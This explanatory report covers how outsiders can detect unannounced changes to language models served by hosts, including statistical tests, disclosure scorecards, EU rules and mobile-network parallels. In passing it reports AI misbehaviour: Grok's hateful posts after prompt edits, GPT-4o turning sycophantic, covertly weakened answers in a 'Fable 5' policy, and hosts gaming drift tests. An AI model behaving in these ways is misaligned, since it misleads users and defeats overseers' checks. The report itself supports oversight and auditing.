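# Detecting unannounced changes to AI models served by third-party hosts

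## What a host runs behind a model name, and where it can change

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. The largest models need more hardware than most of their users own, so most people reach a model through a host, a company that runs it on its own machines and answers requests over the internet. Some hosts, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, run models they developed. Others, such as Together AI and Amazon's Bedrock service, run models from other developers, and several hosts may offer the same model.

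An endpoint is one model name at one host. Users choose a model by its name and know little else about what runs there. The host can change the model, its input text or its output text without changing the name. A silent update is a change that affects behaviour and that the host does not disclose with a version and a date. Endpoints that differ from what their name suggests are not rare. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared 31 endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had published, and found that 11 gave a measurably different distribution of answers.

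An outsider can look for such changes in two ways. Performance monitoring means repeatedly scoring the endpoint's answers on tasks to see whether quality has changed. Re-identification means checking from behaviour whether the model now answering is the one the host named, or the one somebody tested earlier. Both start from the returned answer, the final output of a long chain of software.

### The path of one request

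Suppose a user asks an endpoint for the capital of Australia. The host's software first adds other text to the question. This may include a system prompt (standing instructions from the host or an application's maker), earlier turns of the conversation, or documents retrieved by a search. If the result is longer than the model can take, the software cuts some of it. A chat template then marks who wrote each part, and a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads and writes. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

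A large host has many machines, and routing software picks one for each request. The machines can differ. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes Claude models running on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, each with its own optimisations.

On the chosen machine an inference engine, the software that carries out the model's arithmetic, passes the tokens through the weights. Out comes one number for every token in the vocabulary, its logit. The higher the logit, the likelier the token is to come next. A formula called softmax turns logits into probabilities, with one adjustable setting, the temperature T:

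P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, "Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne", with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 would be 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. At temperature 0.5, Canberra's probability would rise to 86.7%. It would approach 100% as T approaches zero, which is why engineers use a temperature of 0 to mean "always pick the top token". The logprob of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability at temperature 1, so the logprobs in this example are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41.

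The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, often after discarding the least likely tokens. Anthropic, for instance, keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. The engine appends the chosen token and repeats the computation until the model produces a token that ends the answer. Filters may check the text before the host returns it. The answer "Canberra" is the result of one draw, and the logprobs, if the host returns them, also show the user how probable "Sydney" was.

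### Changes to the weights

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, list what a host might run in place of the advertised weights: a smaller member of the same family, a model from another family, a fine-tuned variant or a quantized copy. A host can save a great deal of money by substituting a smaller model. In their hypothetical example, a host advertises Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, but answers with the 70-billion version. The Chinese developer DeepSeek did replace the model behind a name, though it logged the changes openly. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, note that the name deepseek-chat stayed in service from May 2024 while the model behind it went through several versions.

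Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight, and half that at 8 bits. The rounding changes the logits, but usually too little to change which token ranks highest. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes the result as a derived artifact "under the same nominal identity", with different numerical behaviour. The French government runs a public site where people compare models, and *compar:IA* (2026), the paper about that site, warns that some hosts it reaches through the gateway OpenRouter may serve versions at 8 bits or lower without explicit disclosure.

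Fine-tuning is further training on new examples, which changes the model's weights. Hosts do it for ordinary reasons, such as blocking a newly found jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safety training), but it can also be used to make a model worse on purpose. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it disclosed in the model's system card, a safety document, that Fable would give weakened answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes the card's examples of methods: prompt modification, steering vectors (which shift the model's internal activity as it runs), and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which trains only a small set of weights). Users would get no notice, so even someone who had read about the policy in the 319-page card could not tell whether it had caused a particular poor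 answer. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), Anthropic put the affected share of traffic at roughly 0.03%. After an outcry, it agreed to make the limits visible.

### Changes to the inputs

The clearest cases of altered inputs come from Grok, xAI's chatbot, which replies to posts on the social network X. In 2025, changed system prompts reached its users three times.

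In February, users found a new line in the prompt instructing Grok to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI reverted the change, which cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had pushed without asking anyone. Users could detect the change by reading the prompt because xAI had left it open to inspection.

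The second change went live at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, according to an xAI statement reproduced in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about how many times HBO had changed its name (AFP, *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts*, 2025). xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that it had got past the company's code review for prompt changes (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). The company promised to publish its prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

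Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that a change to code upstream of the bot late on July 7 introduced a set of deprecated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. Grok praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic tropes (Gold, *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*). xAI traced the behaviour by ablation (removing parts and running the system again) and blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) quotes from its statement. They told Grok not to fear offending the politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply "just like a human". Because of the line about tone, Grok followed the earlier posts in a thread when they were hateful, which shows that retrieved text can change an answer as much as an instruction can. xAI said the cause was "independent of the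 underlying language model" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*).

xAI was serving its own model in its own product, so these incidents are no guide to how often third-party hosts tamper with prompts. They do show how far a few lines can move a model whose weights stay put. They were also lurid enough for the public to notice quickly, and most prompt changes are not. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, that capped the length of replies. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Only a broader set of evaluations, run after users complained, found a 3% drop on one of them, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

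The same account describes a case of truncation. Starting March 26, Claude Code was meant to drop old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made it drop reasoning on every later turn as well, so the model had less and less record of why it had acted as it did. Users saw it forget things and repeat itself. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, even though it owned every part of the system.

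Published prompts would make such edits easier to trace, but companies differ in what they publish. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credits xAI with releasing its prompts, including text it inserts before requests to Grok's programming interface (API). Anthropic publishes the prompts for its apps, but these do not apply to its API. The institute found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or DeepSeek.

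### Changes to the outputs

A host can change the responses users receive without changing the model or its inputs, most familiarly by using filters. These are usually smaller models that classify a question or an answer, then block it or send the request elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched Fable 5 with a deliberately broad biology filter and kept refining it. A harmless question that the filter flagged at launch may therefore pass later, under the same model name.

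Watermarks are applied during token sampling. A common method adds a constant to the logits of a pseudorandomly chosen part of the vocabulary, so that a detector can later recognise the text by its surplus of these favoured tokens. Gao and colleagues tested a watermark with a constant of 2.5. At temperature 1, this multiplies the odds of a favoured token relative to an unfavoured one by about 12. Readers may not notice the change, but a statistical test should detect it.

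Decoding settings, the rules for choosing tokens, can do more harm than either. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran the same models on different inference engines. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one distilled reasoning model scored 78.47% on the reference software and 61.87% on Ollama, a popular engine. Ollama added an unrequested start-of-text token and applied a default penalty of 1.1 to repeated tokens, which severely handicaps step-by-step reasoning. Testers can largely correct both faults once they know of them.

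### Routing and serving software

A host can also send requests to the wrong servers. On August 5, 2025, Anthropic began sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for very long inputs, which made the answers worse. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users repeatedly got worse answers while others noticed nothing. On Amazon Bedrock, misrouting for the same model peaked at 0.18% of requests.

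Two other faults in the same weeks were in the software that picks tokens. One occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a Thai greeting might appear in an English answer. The other, a compiler bug, sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration. Anthropic's standard evaluations did not detect the problems, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

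Changing the software that runs a model can change its output even when the software has no fault. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing only the attention backend, the component that computes how tokens influence one another, produced different text on 39 to 55% of prompts. Much of the difference comes from ordinary numerical variation, and the new text is not necessarily worse.

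An outside observer can't easily tell which of these parts has changed. *DiFR* (2025) compared several hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with a reference copy and found Groq close to it and Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra further away. Heavy quantization could explain the larger differences, but so could a harmless difference in tokenizer or chat template. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues choose not to separate the causes, arguing that any systematic difference can break an application or spoil an experiment. That is reasonable for a researcher who needs exact reproduction, but less helpful to a customer who wants to know whether the host has cheated. Abraham and Bucknall observe that governance frameworks focus mainly on the weights, while many changes happen in prompts, filters and routing.

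### Who wants to know, and what they can see

Application developers want to avoid sudden regressions, and researchers want results that others can repeat. Regulators assess a model once and then assume that the API keeps serving it, as Chauvin and colleagues point out. An evaluator's published score is of little use if the host ran something else, which is the problem the French site faces. Developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, risk their reputations because users may judge a model by a careless host's version of it.

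*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access, in which evaluators see only the returned text, as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Text with logprobs is a form of grey-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes this access as valuable because an evaluator can estimate the model's probabilities directly instead of by repeated sampling. Hosts decide who gets logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt to every endpoint on OpenRouter; 710 answered, and 164 of those (23%) returned logprobs, for between 5 and 20 tokens each. In a March 2025 survey, Cai and colleagues list up to 20 logprobs at OpenAI and DeepSeek, and none at Anthropic or Amazon Bedrock.

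White-box access means being able to inspect a model's weights and internal activity. Outsiders do not have this access to a hosted endpoint, even when the model's weights are public. Anyone with enough hardware can download Llama, run it and compare its answers with a host's, but they still cannot inspect the host's copy. Only the developer and any hosts it licenses hold a closed model's weights, so everyone else must use the developer's own endpoint or earlier samples from the endpoint under test as the reference. Earlier samples can reveal a change since they were taken, but they cannot show whether the endpoint was serving the advertised model at that time.

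### Reading a statistical test

Because answers involve chance, two samples from an unchanged endpoint will differ, so an auditor has to decide how much difference is enough to flag the endpoint. In a hypothesis test, the auditor sets this threshold in advance. The test assumes that nothing has changed (the null hypothesis) and flags the endpoint if the data would be sufficiently unusual under that assumption.

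An auditor can test an endpoint with a prompt to which the original model answers "yes" half the time and "no" otherwise. The auditor sends the prompt 20 times and flags the endpoint if "yes" comes up 5 times or fewer, or 15 times or more. The test flags an unchanged endpoint 4.1% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. If the host has swapped in a model that says "yes" 70% of the time, the test flags the endpoint 42% of the time, which is its power against this particular change. It therefore misses the swap more often than not, so the lack of a flag doesn't prove that the model is unchanged. With 100 requests, and a flag at 39 or fewer or 61 or more "yes" answers, the false-alarm rate is 3.5% and the power against the same swap is about 98%.

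The auditor can also loosen the rule. Flagging a change when the count is 6 or fewer, or 14 or more, out of 20 raises power to 61%, but it also raises the false-alarm rate to 11.5%. Plotting power against false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under it, the ROC AUC, summarizes the test as the chance that a run on a changed endpoint looks more extreme than a run on an unchanged one, with ties counting half. The AUC is 0.5 for a coin toss, 1 for a perfect test, and 0.82 for the 20-request test.

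Many studies also report a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Sixteen "yes" answers out of 20 give a p-value of 0.012. A small p-value is weaker evidence of a change when an auditor tests often. The 20-request test would raise about 360 false alarms if it ran every hour for a year on an endpoint that never changed.

The example makes the auditor's task easier by treating the original 50% as known. Usually the auditor has only a sample from the reference and must compare two noisy samples. A permutation test does this by pooling the answers, splitting them at random into two groups many times, and counting how often the groups differ at least as much as the original samples did.

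## When a change counts as unannounced

Users can reasonably expect to hear about changes to a model, though hosts have good reasons to make them and few users would want an endpoint that never changes. Abraham and Bucknall call an update silent if it has no disclosed version and date. Elsewhere in the paper, they add that the change must materially affect what users see. That condition is worth keeping, because without it, moving a model to an identical server without notice would count as a silent update.

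### Disclosed updates, moving aliases and unknown faults

A change counts as announced if the host publishes the new version and the date it took effect, whether or not anyone reads the notice. Users can then work out which version produced an answer they received last June. A blog post about "general improvements" doesn't count because it gives neither the version nor the date.

Changes to aliases are harder to classify. An alias is a model name that the host may point to different snapshots over time, while a snapshot is one fixed version that the host promises not to change. Many companies warn that their aliases move. Google documents an alias that always points to the latest stable Gemini model, and Groq documents that it automatically routes requests for older Llama names to newer versions. Users who read such a warning know to expect changes, but not when a change happens or which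 versions are involved. By Abraham and Bucknall's definition, a move is therefore silent unless the host also publishes its date and the new version. Only two of the nine developers they examined publish a central list of the snapshot each alias currently points to.

Some unannounced changes are faults that the host does not know about. When Anthropic misrouted requests in August 2025, it could not announce the error before finding it. The definition has no condition about knowledge or intent, so the fault counts as a silent update, at least until Anthropic published its postmortem. This is right for detection, because an outsider sees the same altered answers whether or not the host knows about the fault. But it is a poor basis for blame, and a duty to announce changes cannot cover a fault that the host has missed.

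### Ten releases under one name

The model name deepseek-chat is a good test of the definition. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists ten releases under that name between May 2024 and December 2025, then one last change before the name's scheduled retirement.

| Date of log entry | Model behind deepseek-chat | Days until the next change |
|---|---|---|
| May 17, 2024 | V2-0517 | 42 |
| June 28, 2024 | V2-0628 | 69 |
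| September 5, 2024 | V2.5 | 96 |
| December 10, 2024 | V2.5-1210 | 16 |
| December 26, 2024 | V3 | 88 |
| March 24, 2025 | V3-0324 | 150 |
| August 21, 2025 | V3.1 | 32 |
| September 22, 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | 7 |
| September 29, 2025 | V3.2-Exp | 63 |
| December 1, 2025 | V3.2 | 144 |
| April 24, 2026 | V4-Flash | 91 (to the closing date) |

Every row has a version and a date, so none of these changes was unannounced. The changes were still large. For example, V3-0324 raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 39.6 to 59.4. Someone who tested deepseek-chat on September 21, 2025, and published the results nine days later would have described a model that had since been replaced twice. A program that used the name deepseek-chat throughout needed no edits until July 24, 2026, the date DeepSeek had announced for retiring the name, so the program's owner could have missed all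 ten replacements.

The log covers model releases, new API features and prices, but has no entries on numerical precision, so it cannot rule out a silent change between two releases. It also contains at least one apparent error. The entry for January 20, 2025, introduces deepseek-reasoner as the new model R1, but then gives the same name for calling V3.

Users also can't tell from a name's spelling whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot, so they have to find out what the company promises about each name. DeepSeek has changed the model behind deepseek-v4-flash, even though the name looks like a fixed version. On July 31, 2026, it switched the name to a retrained model with the same architecture and size, and on September 10 it began temporarily routing the name to V4.1 Flash. Anthropic, by contrast, has used undated names for fixed snapshots since the Claude 4.6 generation, according to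 Abraham and Bucknall.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard in August 2026 to find out how often companies make such promises and whether outsiders can check them. It covers nine developers that run their own APIs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts (Amazon Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate). It has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs, retirement notices and safety evaluations, and four more for hosts only.

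One rater answered the questions from public documents and ordinary API access, recording a source, a date and a verbatim passage for each score. Where pages had changed, the rater used archived copies from up to a year earlier. A co-author then audited whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not score the companies again. The study therefore did not measure how closely two independent raters would agree, and small differences in rank mean little. OpenAI had the most points, 23 out of 37, but Cohere had a slightly higher percentage because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. Meta had the fewest points, 8, but its API was partly closed to the public during the study, which limited what the rater could check.

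All nine developers expose versioned names, and five document a way to pin a snapshot. Eight keep a change log, but only two use it to flag changes relevant to safety. None of the seven that also run a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using. DeepSeek has since done something close to this in its log entry for October 17, 2026, which names the version then serving its website and app.

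The largest gap is in linking safety evaluations to the models that users reach. Seven of the nine developers publish quantitative safety results, and six compare them across versions. But OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without matching them to API names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Only Anthropic names the evaluated snapshot, and only in part. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 describes evaluations of the final released snapshot, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores across several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

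Abraham and Bucknall found that none of nine developers lets an outsider tie an API answer to the published evaluation of the model that produced it, but they describe this criterion in two ways. In their table of definitions, an outsider must be able to map an answer to the right evaluation document using public information, but in their discussion, the outsider must be able to verify that the served system is identical to the evaluated one. Anthropic arguably comes close to the weaker standard for Opus 4.7. No developer could meet the stronger one with documents alone, because the model name in an API response is only an unverified claim by the host.

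Third-party hosts add differences of their own. Together AI was the only one of the seven to disclose the numerical precision of individual models. It serves OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format called MXFP4, while Groq serves the same model without stating the precision. Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until September 10. Replicate came closest to providing a checkable version, because it gives each deployment an identifier computed from the deployment's content.

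All of these scores measure disclosure, so a company's score doesn't show whether it has made silent updates.

### Why a safety evaluation needs a fixed object

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) argue in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that when a system changes but keeps its name, an earlier safety evaluation no longer refers to the system now under that name. They contrast hosted models with ordinary software, where public vulnerability records list the affected versions. Anyone can check whether their copy is on the list because a given version does not change after release.

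Their formal version starts with a configuration, s, which includes everything that could materially affect the evaluated behaviour, from the weights and prompts to the filters, serving code and hardware. A request is made in some context c, such as a time, a region or an account. In that context the name i leads to a configuration:

r(i; c) = s

The name is stable over a set of contexts C if it leads to the same s in all of them. A safety claim is "bound" if the name is stable over all the contexts in which people mean to use the claim, and "unbound" otherwise.

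Suppose a laboratory finds in March that a hosted model refuses 98% of a set of dangerous requests, and a hospital relies on this figure in June. The hospital needs the figure to have been correct and the host to still serve the tested configuration under the same name. If the host replaced the model in April, the laboratory's result may be correct and still give the hospital no information about the system it is using. A researcher who repeats the test in June and gets 90% cannot tell from the name whether the original result was wrong, the two methods differ, or the model changed.

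The main example is GPT-4o. In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that the model had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI attributed this to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and reversed the update within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, and researchers who had evaluated it days earlier could not know whether their findings still held.

The argument depends on three premises, and they are not equally secure.

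One premise is that a claim about a configuration lapses when the configuration changes. Taken strictly, this would void every evaluation each time a host updated a driver. Ristea and Mavroudis avoid that result by counting only "materially different" configurations, but someone must then decide which differences are material, and an outsider can decide only by measuring behaviour. A small change in rounding is also very unlikely to matter if a regulator requires a refusal rate of 80% and the model scored 98%. And the hospital could rerun the test in June without learning whether the model had changed. The premise holds best for evaluations that are too expensive to repeat or that outsiders cannot repeat, which include many dangerous-capability tests.

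Another premise is that configurations change behind fixed names. This is certain for aliases, as deepseek-chat shows, but the evidence for snapshots is weaker. Ristea and Mavroudis studied system_fingerprint, a short code that OpenAI returned with answers and described as identifying the backend configuration. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, they collected 69,600 codes from six OpenAI model names, sending the same prompt from one account at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed. If each name had one configuration and each configuration one code, they would have seen at most six distinct codes. The dated snapshot gpt-4o-2024-05-13 returned 37, and gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 returned 163.

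The system_fingerprint codes carry some information. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the snapshot it pointed to according to OpenAI's documentation, and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots. But OpenAI has never published what exactly determines the code, and it has since marked the field as deprecated. A new code might mean new weights, or only a different group of machines. The study therefore shows that system_fingerprint is useless as a stable identifier, but not that any snapshot changed its behaviour.

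The last premise is that nobody can later recover which configuration an evaluator tested. A good log partly solves this problem. If an evaluator used deepseek-chat on June 10, 2025, the log shows that the model was V3-0324, and anyone who has that version's weights can test the model again, though without the prompts, filters and serving software used that day. If the developer has withdrawn a closed model, even the model cannot be retested.

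So the argument works against undated changes to systems that outsiders cannot rerun, but is much weaker where companies log their releases and keep old snapshots available. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) had already listed as an open question how to verify that the deployed version of a model is the one that was audited. The paper suggests public registries of versions, but adds that it is unclear what a registry should record or how anyone would check the entries.

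### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, that have applied to newly released models since August 2, 2025. The Commission's powers to request information, demand access to models or order recalls began a year later, following the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

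A voluntary code of practice spells out how developers can comply, though they may show compliance in other ways. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Cohere among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and AI21 are not on the list.

The *Transparency Chapter* of the European Commission's code commits signatories to keep their model documentation up to date. The detailed rules on changes are in the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which applies only to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. It was written on the assumption that this would cover about 5 to 15 companies. Each company must give the EU's AI Office a report that describes the model's versions on the market, includes the system prompt and explains why the risks are acceptable.

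A developer must update this report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Examples include a material change in the model's capabilities or tendencies through further training, new tools or more computation per answer. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market. The update needs a changelog, a version number and a date, and the AI Office must normally receive it within five business days. A developer must also send an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies.

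The code has developers give a regulator the version number and date that Abraham and Bucknall ask for, but it calls for published summaries only "as necessary". A developer can therefore comply and still update a model without telling users. Whether a report is due also depends on risk. If a host rounds a model's weights more coarsely and the model gets slightly worse at arithmetic, the case for its safety is probably unaffected, and no report is due.

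These duties apply less directly to third-party hosts, because they fall on a model's provider, usually its developer. A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself, but the Commission's guidelines set an indicative threshold for this of one-third of the original training computation. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) reports a criticism by Hacker and Holweg that this measure may miss techniques that need little computation but have large effects, such as editing single facts in a model or steering its internal activity. Quantization and a new system prompt need almost no training computation either. A host that made only such changes would stay far below the threshold and would seem to have no duty under these rules to tell its customers.

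### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall consider terms such as "material change" too vague to enforce. They instead propose three triggers, each of which creates a different duty.

A capability trigger would apply when a change shifts benchmark scores by more than a set threshold, significantly alters refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or introduces a dangerous capability. The company would then have to repeat the full safety evaluation. The 20-point rise in deepseek-chat's AIME score would presumably exceed any sensible threshold.

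Under a drift trigger, a company would have to update its documentation when a model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a calibrated amount, even if its benchmark scores stay the same. A component trigger would require no measurement. The company would have to log, within a fixed period, any change to a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing policy, tokenizer, set of tools or computing budget. Anthropic would have had to log the line it added to Claude Code's prompt in April 2026, even though the company's first tests found no harm from the change.

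Abraham and Bucknall's proposal does not yet specify how to set the thresholds or which behaviours matter. Their list of components also omits quantization and the inference engine, perhaps because they class quantization as a change to the model. A host could therefore switch from 16-bit to 8-bit weights without disclosing it, as long as the drift stayed under the threshold. Adding numerical precision to the list would close this gap with little effort, since Together AI already publishes that information.

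A more general objection is that companies would optimise for the test. If a host knows which prompts measure drift, it can keep the answers to those prompts stable while others change. Abraham and Bucknall accept this, and suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving qualified outsiders a secret set, though they expect neither to remove the problem. Ristea and Mavroudis would use public and private prompts together. Anyone could repeat the public part of the test, while the private part, replaced from time to time, would serve as a check on it. If the public answers held steady and the private ones changed, the host would need to explain the difference.

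Keeping prompts private is hard because the host receives every one that a tester sends. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore want testers to vary their accounts, locations and timing so that the prompts blend in with ordinary traffic. The component trigger avoids this problem because it has no score to optimise, but it depends entirely on the host's honesty. An inspector would need access to the host's internal records to find a missing entry.

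Companies would also object to the cost, and to giving regulators more information to use against them. Abraham and Bucknall reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing changes. Mobile-network engineers have been debating similar reports for models they update after deployment.

### Contracts that restrict testing

Terms of service may prevent a customer who suspects a silent update from testing for one. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking. Cohere has the clearest restriction, a ban on using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The count also includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI, whose broader clauses against building competing products could plausibly be stretched to cover benchmarking. Among the hosts, Together AI, the only one that disclosed its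 precision model by model, prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

The practical effect of these clauses is uncertain. Abraham and Bucknall's example of enforcement is Anthropic cutting off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under a competing-product clause. Press reports mentioned benchmarking among the concerns. Because OpenAI is a direct rival, this is weak evidence of how a company would treat a university. Researchers have continued to test hosts and name them in published results, as *DiFR* did with Groq and DeepInfra. The clauses may still deter a small company that depends on its API account, or an auditor whose lawyers review the terms beforehand.

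The European code offers some protection. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models with systemic risk, and may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or publishing their findings. The evaluators must meet conditions such as not disrupting the service, and the developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. All six developers whose terms restrict benchmarking have signed this chapter. But they choose the evaluators by their own published criteria, and the protection does not cover ordinary customers or people testing an open-weight model at a third-party host.

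Abraham and Bucknall propose a wider legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking in auditing, governance and academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a set period. The timing of that notice would matter, since a host warned in advance could behave well during the test. The ban on commercial purposes would also exclude many of those with the most reason to check, the businesses that pay for a named model and want to know whether they are getting it.

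## How mobile-network standards treat models updated in the field

Phone makers can update the machine-learning models on phones they have already sold. The mobile network then depends on the output of a model that no test lab examined before the phone went on sale, and the operator cannot inspect the phone to see what changed. A customer of a third-party host is in much the same position. Telecoms engineers have debated these updates since at least 2024, in public documents that record each company's position.

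Operators and makers of phones and network equipment debate and write the standards for mobile networks in 3GPP, the 3rd Generation Partnership Project, which issues them in numbered releases. Its technical report TR 38.843 covers AI on the radio link between phone and base station. The first version dates from December 2023 and belongs to Release 18. *AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN* (Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Release 19 turned some of the report's findings into binding specifications. Work on Release 20 continues into 2027, alongside the first studies for 6G.

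### What the network relies on

A 5G base station can concentrate its signal into narrow beams and has to find the one that reaches each phone best. Measuring every beam takes time and radio capacity. In the test set-up in 3GPP's *Status Report to TSG* (2025), a phone measures 8 beams and a model predicts the strongest of 32.

Another use is channel compression. The phone measures how the signal from each of the base station's antennas changes on the way. An encoder on the phone compresses the measurements into a short message, and a decoder at the base station expands it. 3GPP's draft *Proposed update for TR 38.843 with RAN4 part* (August 2025) describes trials in which the encoder reduced 832 numbers to 32. Each of the 32 was then rounded to 2 bits, which made the message 64 bits long.

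These models are much smaller than language models. In an example quoted in 3GPP's *Topic Summary for [118][107] 6G AI* (2026), a "complex" model has 1 to 10 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has at least 40,000 times as many. Each radio model also has a single task with a correct answer that can be measured. To check beam predictions, the base station sends some of the beams that the phone would normally skip, and the phone measures them. The operator then counts how often, over the last N checks, at least one of the M strongest beams was among the model's top K predictions.

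Checking the model uses some of the capacity it was meant to save. If the phone measures 8 beams in most rounds but all 32 in every tenth round, it measures 10.4 per round on average, which loses a tenth of the saving. When the results are poor, the base station can switch to another model or fall back to the older method without AI. 3GPP calls the whole process, from training a model to replacing it, life-cycle management.

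### Management by functionality or by model ID

TR 38.843 allows two kinds of life-cycle management. In management by functionality, the base station turns a function such as beam prediction on or off, and the phone chooses the model that carries it out. In management by model ID, each model has an identifier that the phone and base station share, so the base station can select or switch off a specific model.

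A functionality is like a host's model alias, and a model ID is more like a snapshot name if a changed model always gets a new ID.

Release 19 leans towards reporting functionalities rather than identifying models. Under School of Specs' *38.300v19.3.0*, a copy of the 3GPP specification, the phone tells the base station which functionalities it supports, then works out which apply at the moment, based partly on the models it has available and partly on conditions "internally known by UE" (user equipment, here the phone). 3GPP's *Summary#1 for other aspects of AI/ML model and data* (2025), a moderator's draft, lists model identification among the "controversial topics" that Release 19 would only study.

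For beam prediction, the specification's "associated ID" stands for conditions on the network's side, such as an antenna arrangement that the operator prefers not to describe. The phone uses the ID to pick a suitable model. The operator can't use it to find out which model the phone picked or whether the phone's maker has replaced that model.

### Options for checking an update

In conformance testing, a lab checks that a phone meets 3GPP's minimum requirements before it goes on sale. The working group RAN4 writes the radio requirements and has led the debate on "post-deployment handling", its term for what should happen when a model changes after that testing. A tentative agreement from October 2024, quoted in a 3GPP draft, listed three options.

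One approach was to validate an updated model before activating it on phones in use, taking the phone's hardware into account. Another was to let the update go live, monitor its performance, and switch models or fall back if the results were poor. The third was to record the inputs to the phone's model during the original conformance test. The phone's maker could later run an updated model on the recording and compare its output with the correct answers, without taking the phone back to a lab.

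The draft treated the recording as one way of carrying out the first option, so later documents list two options. The recording captures the quirks of a real phone's receiver, but it covers only the conditions that the lab tested. A company that keeps the recording could also train its next model on it, and that model would then do well on the recording whether or not it worked well in the field.

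The same draft distinguishes two reasons why performance may fall in the field. The maker may have updated the model, or the phone may have moved into conditions unlike those in the training data (data drift). The draft treats monitoring as necessary for drift, because there is no new model to validate beforehand, so companies have a choice only for updates.

### Why China Mobile wanted more than one check

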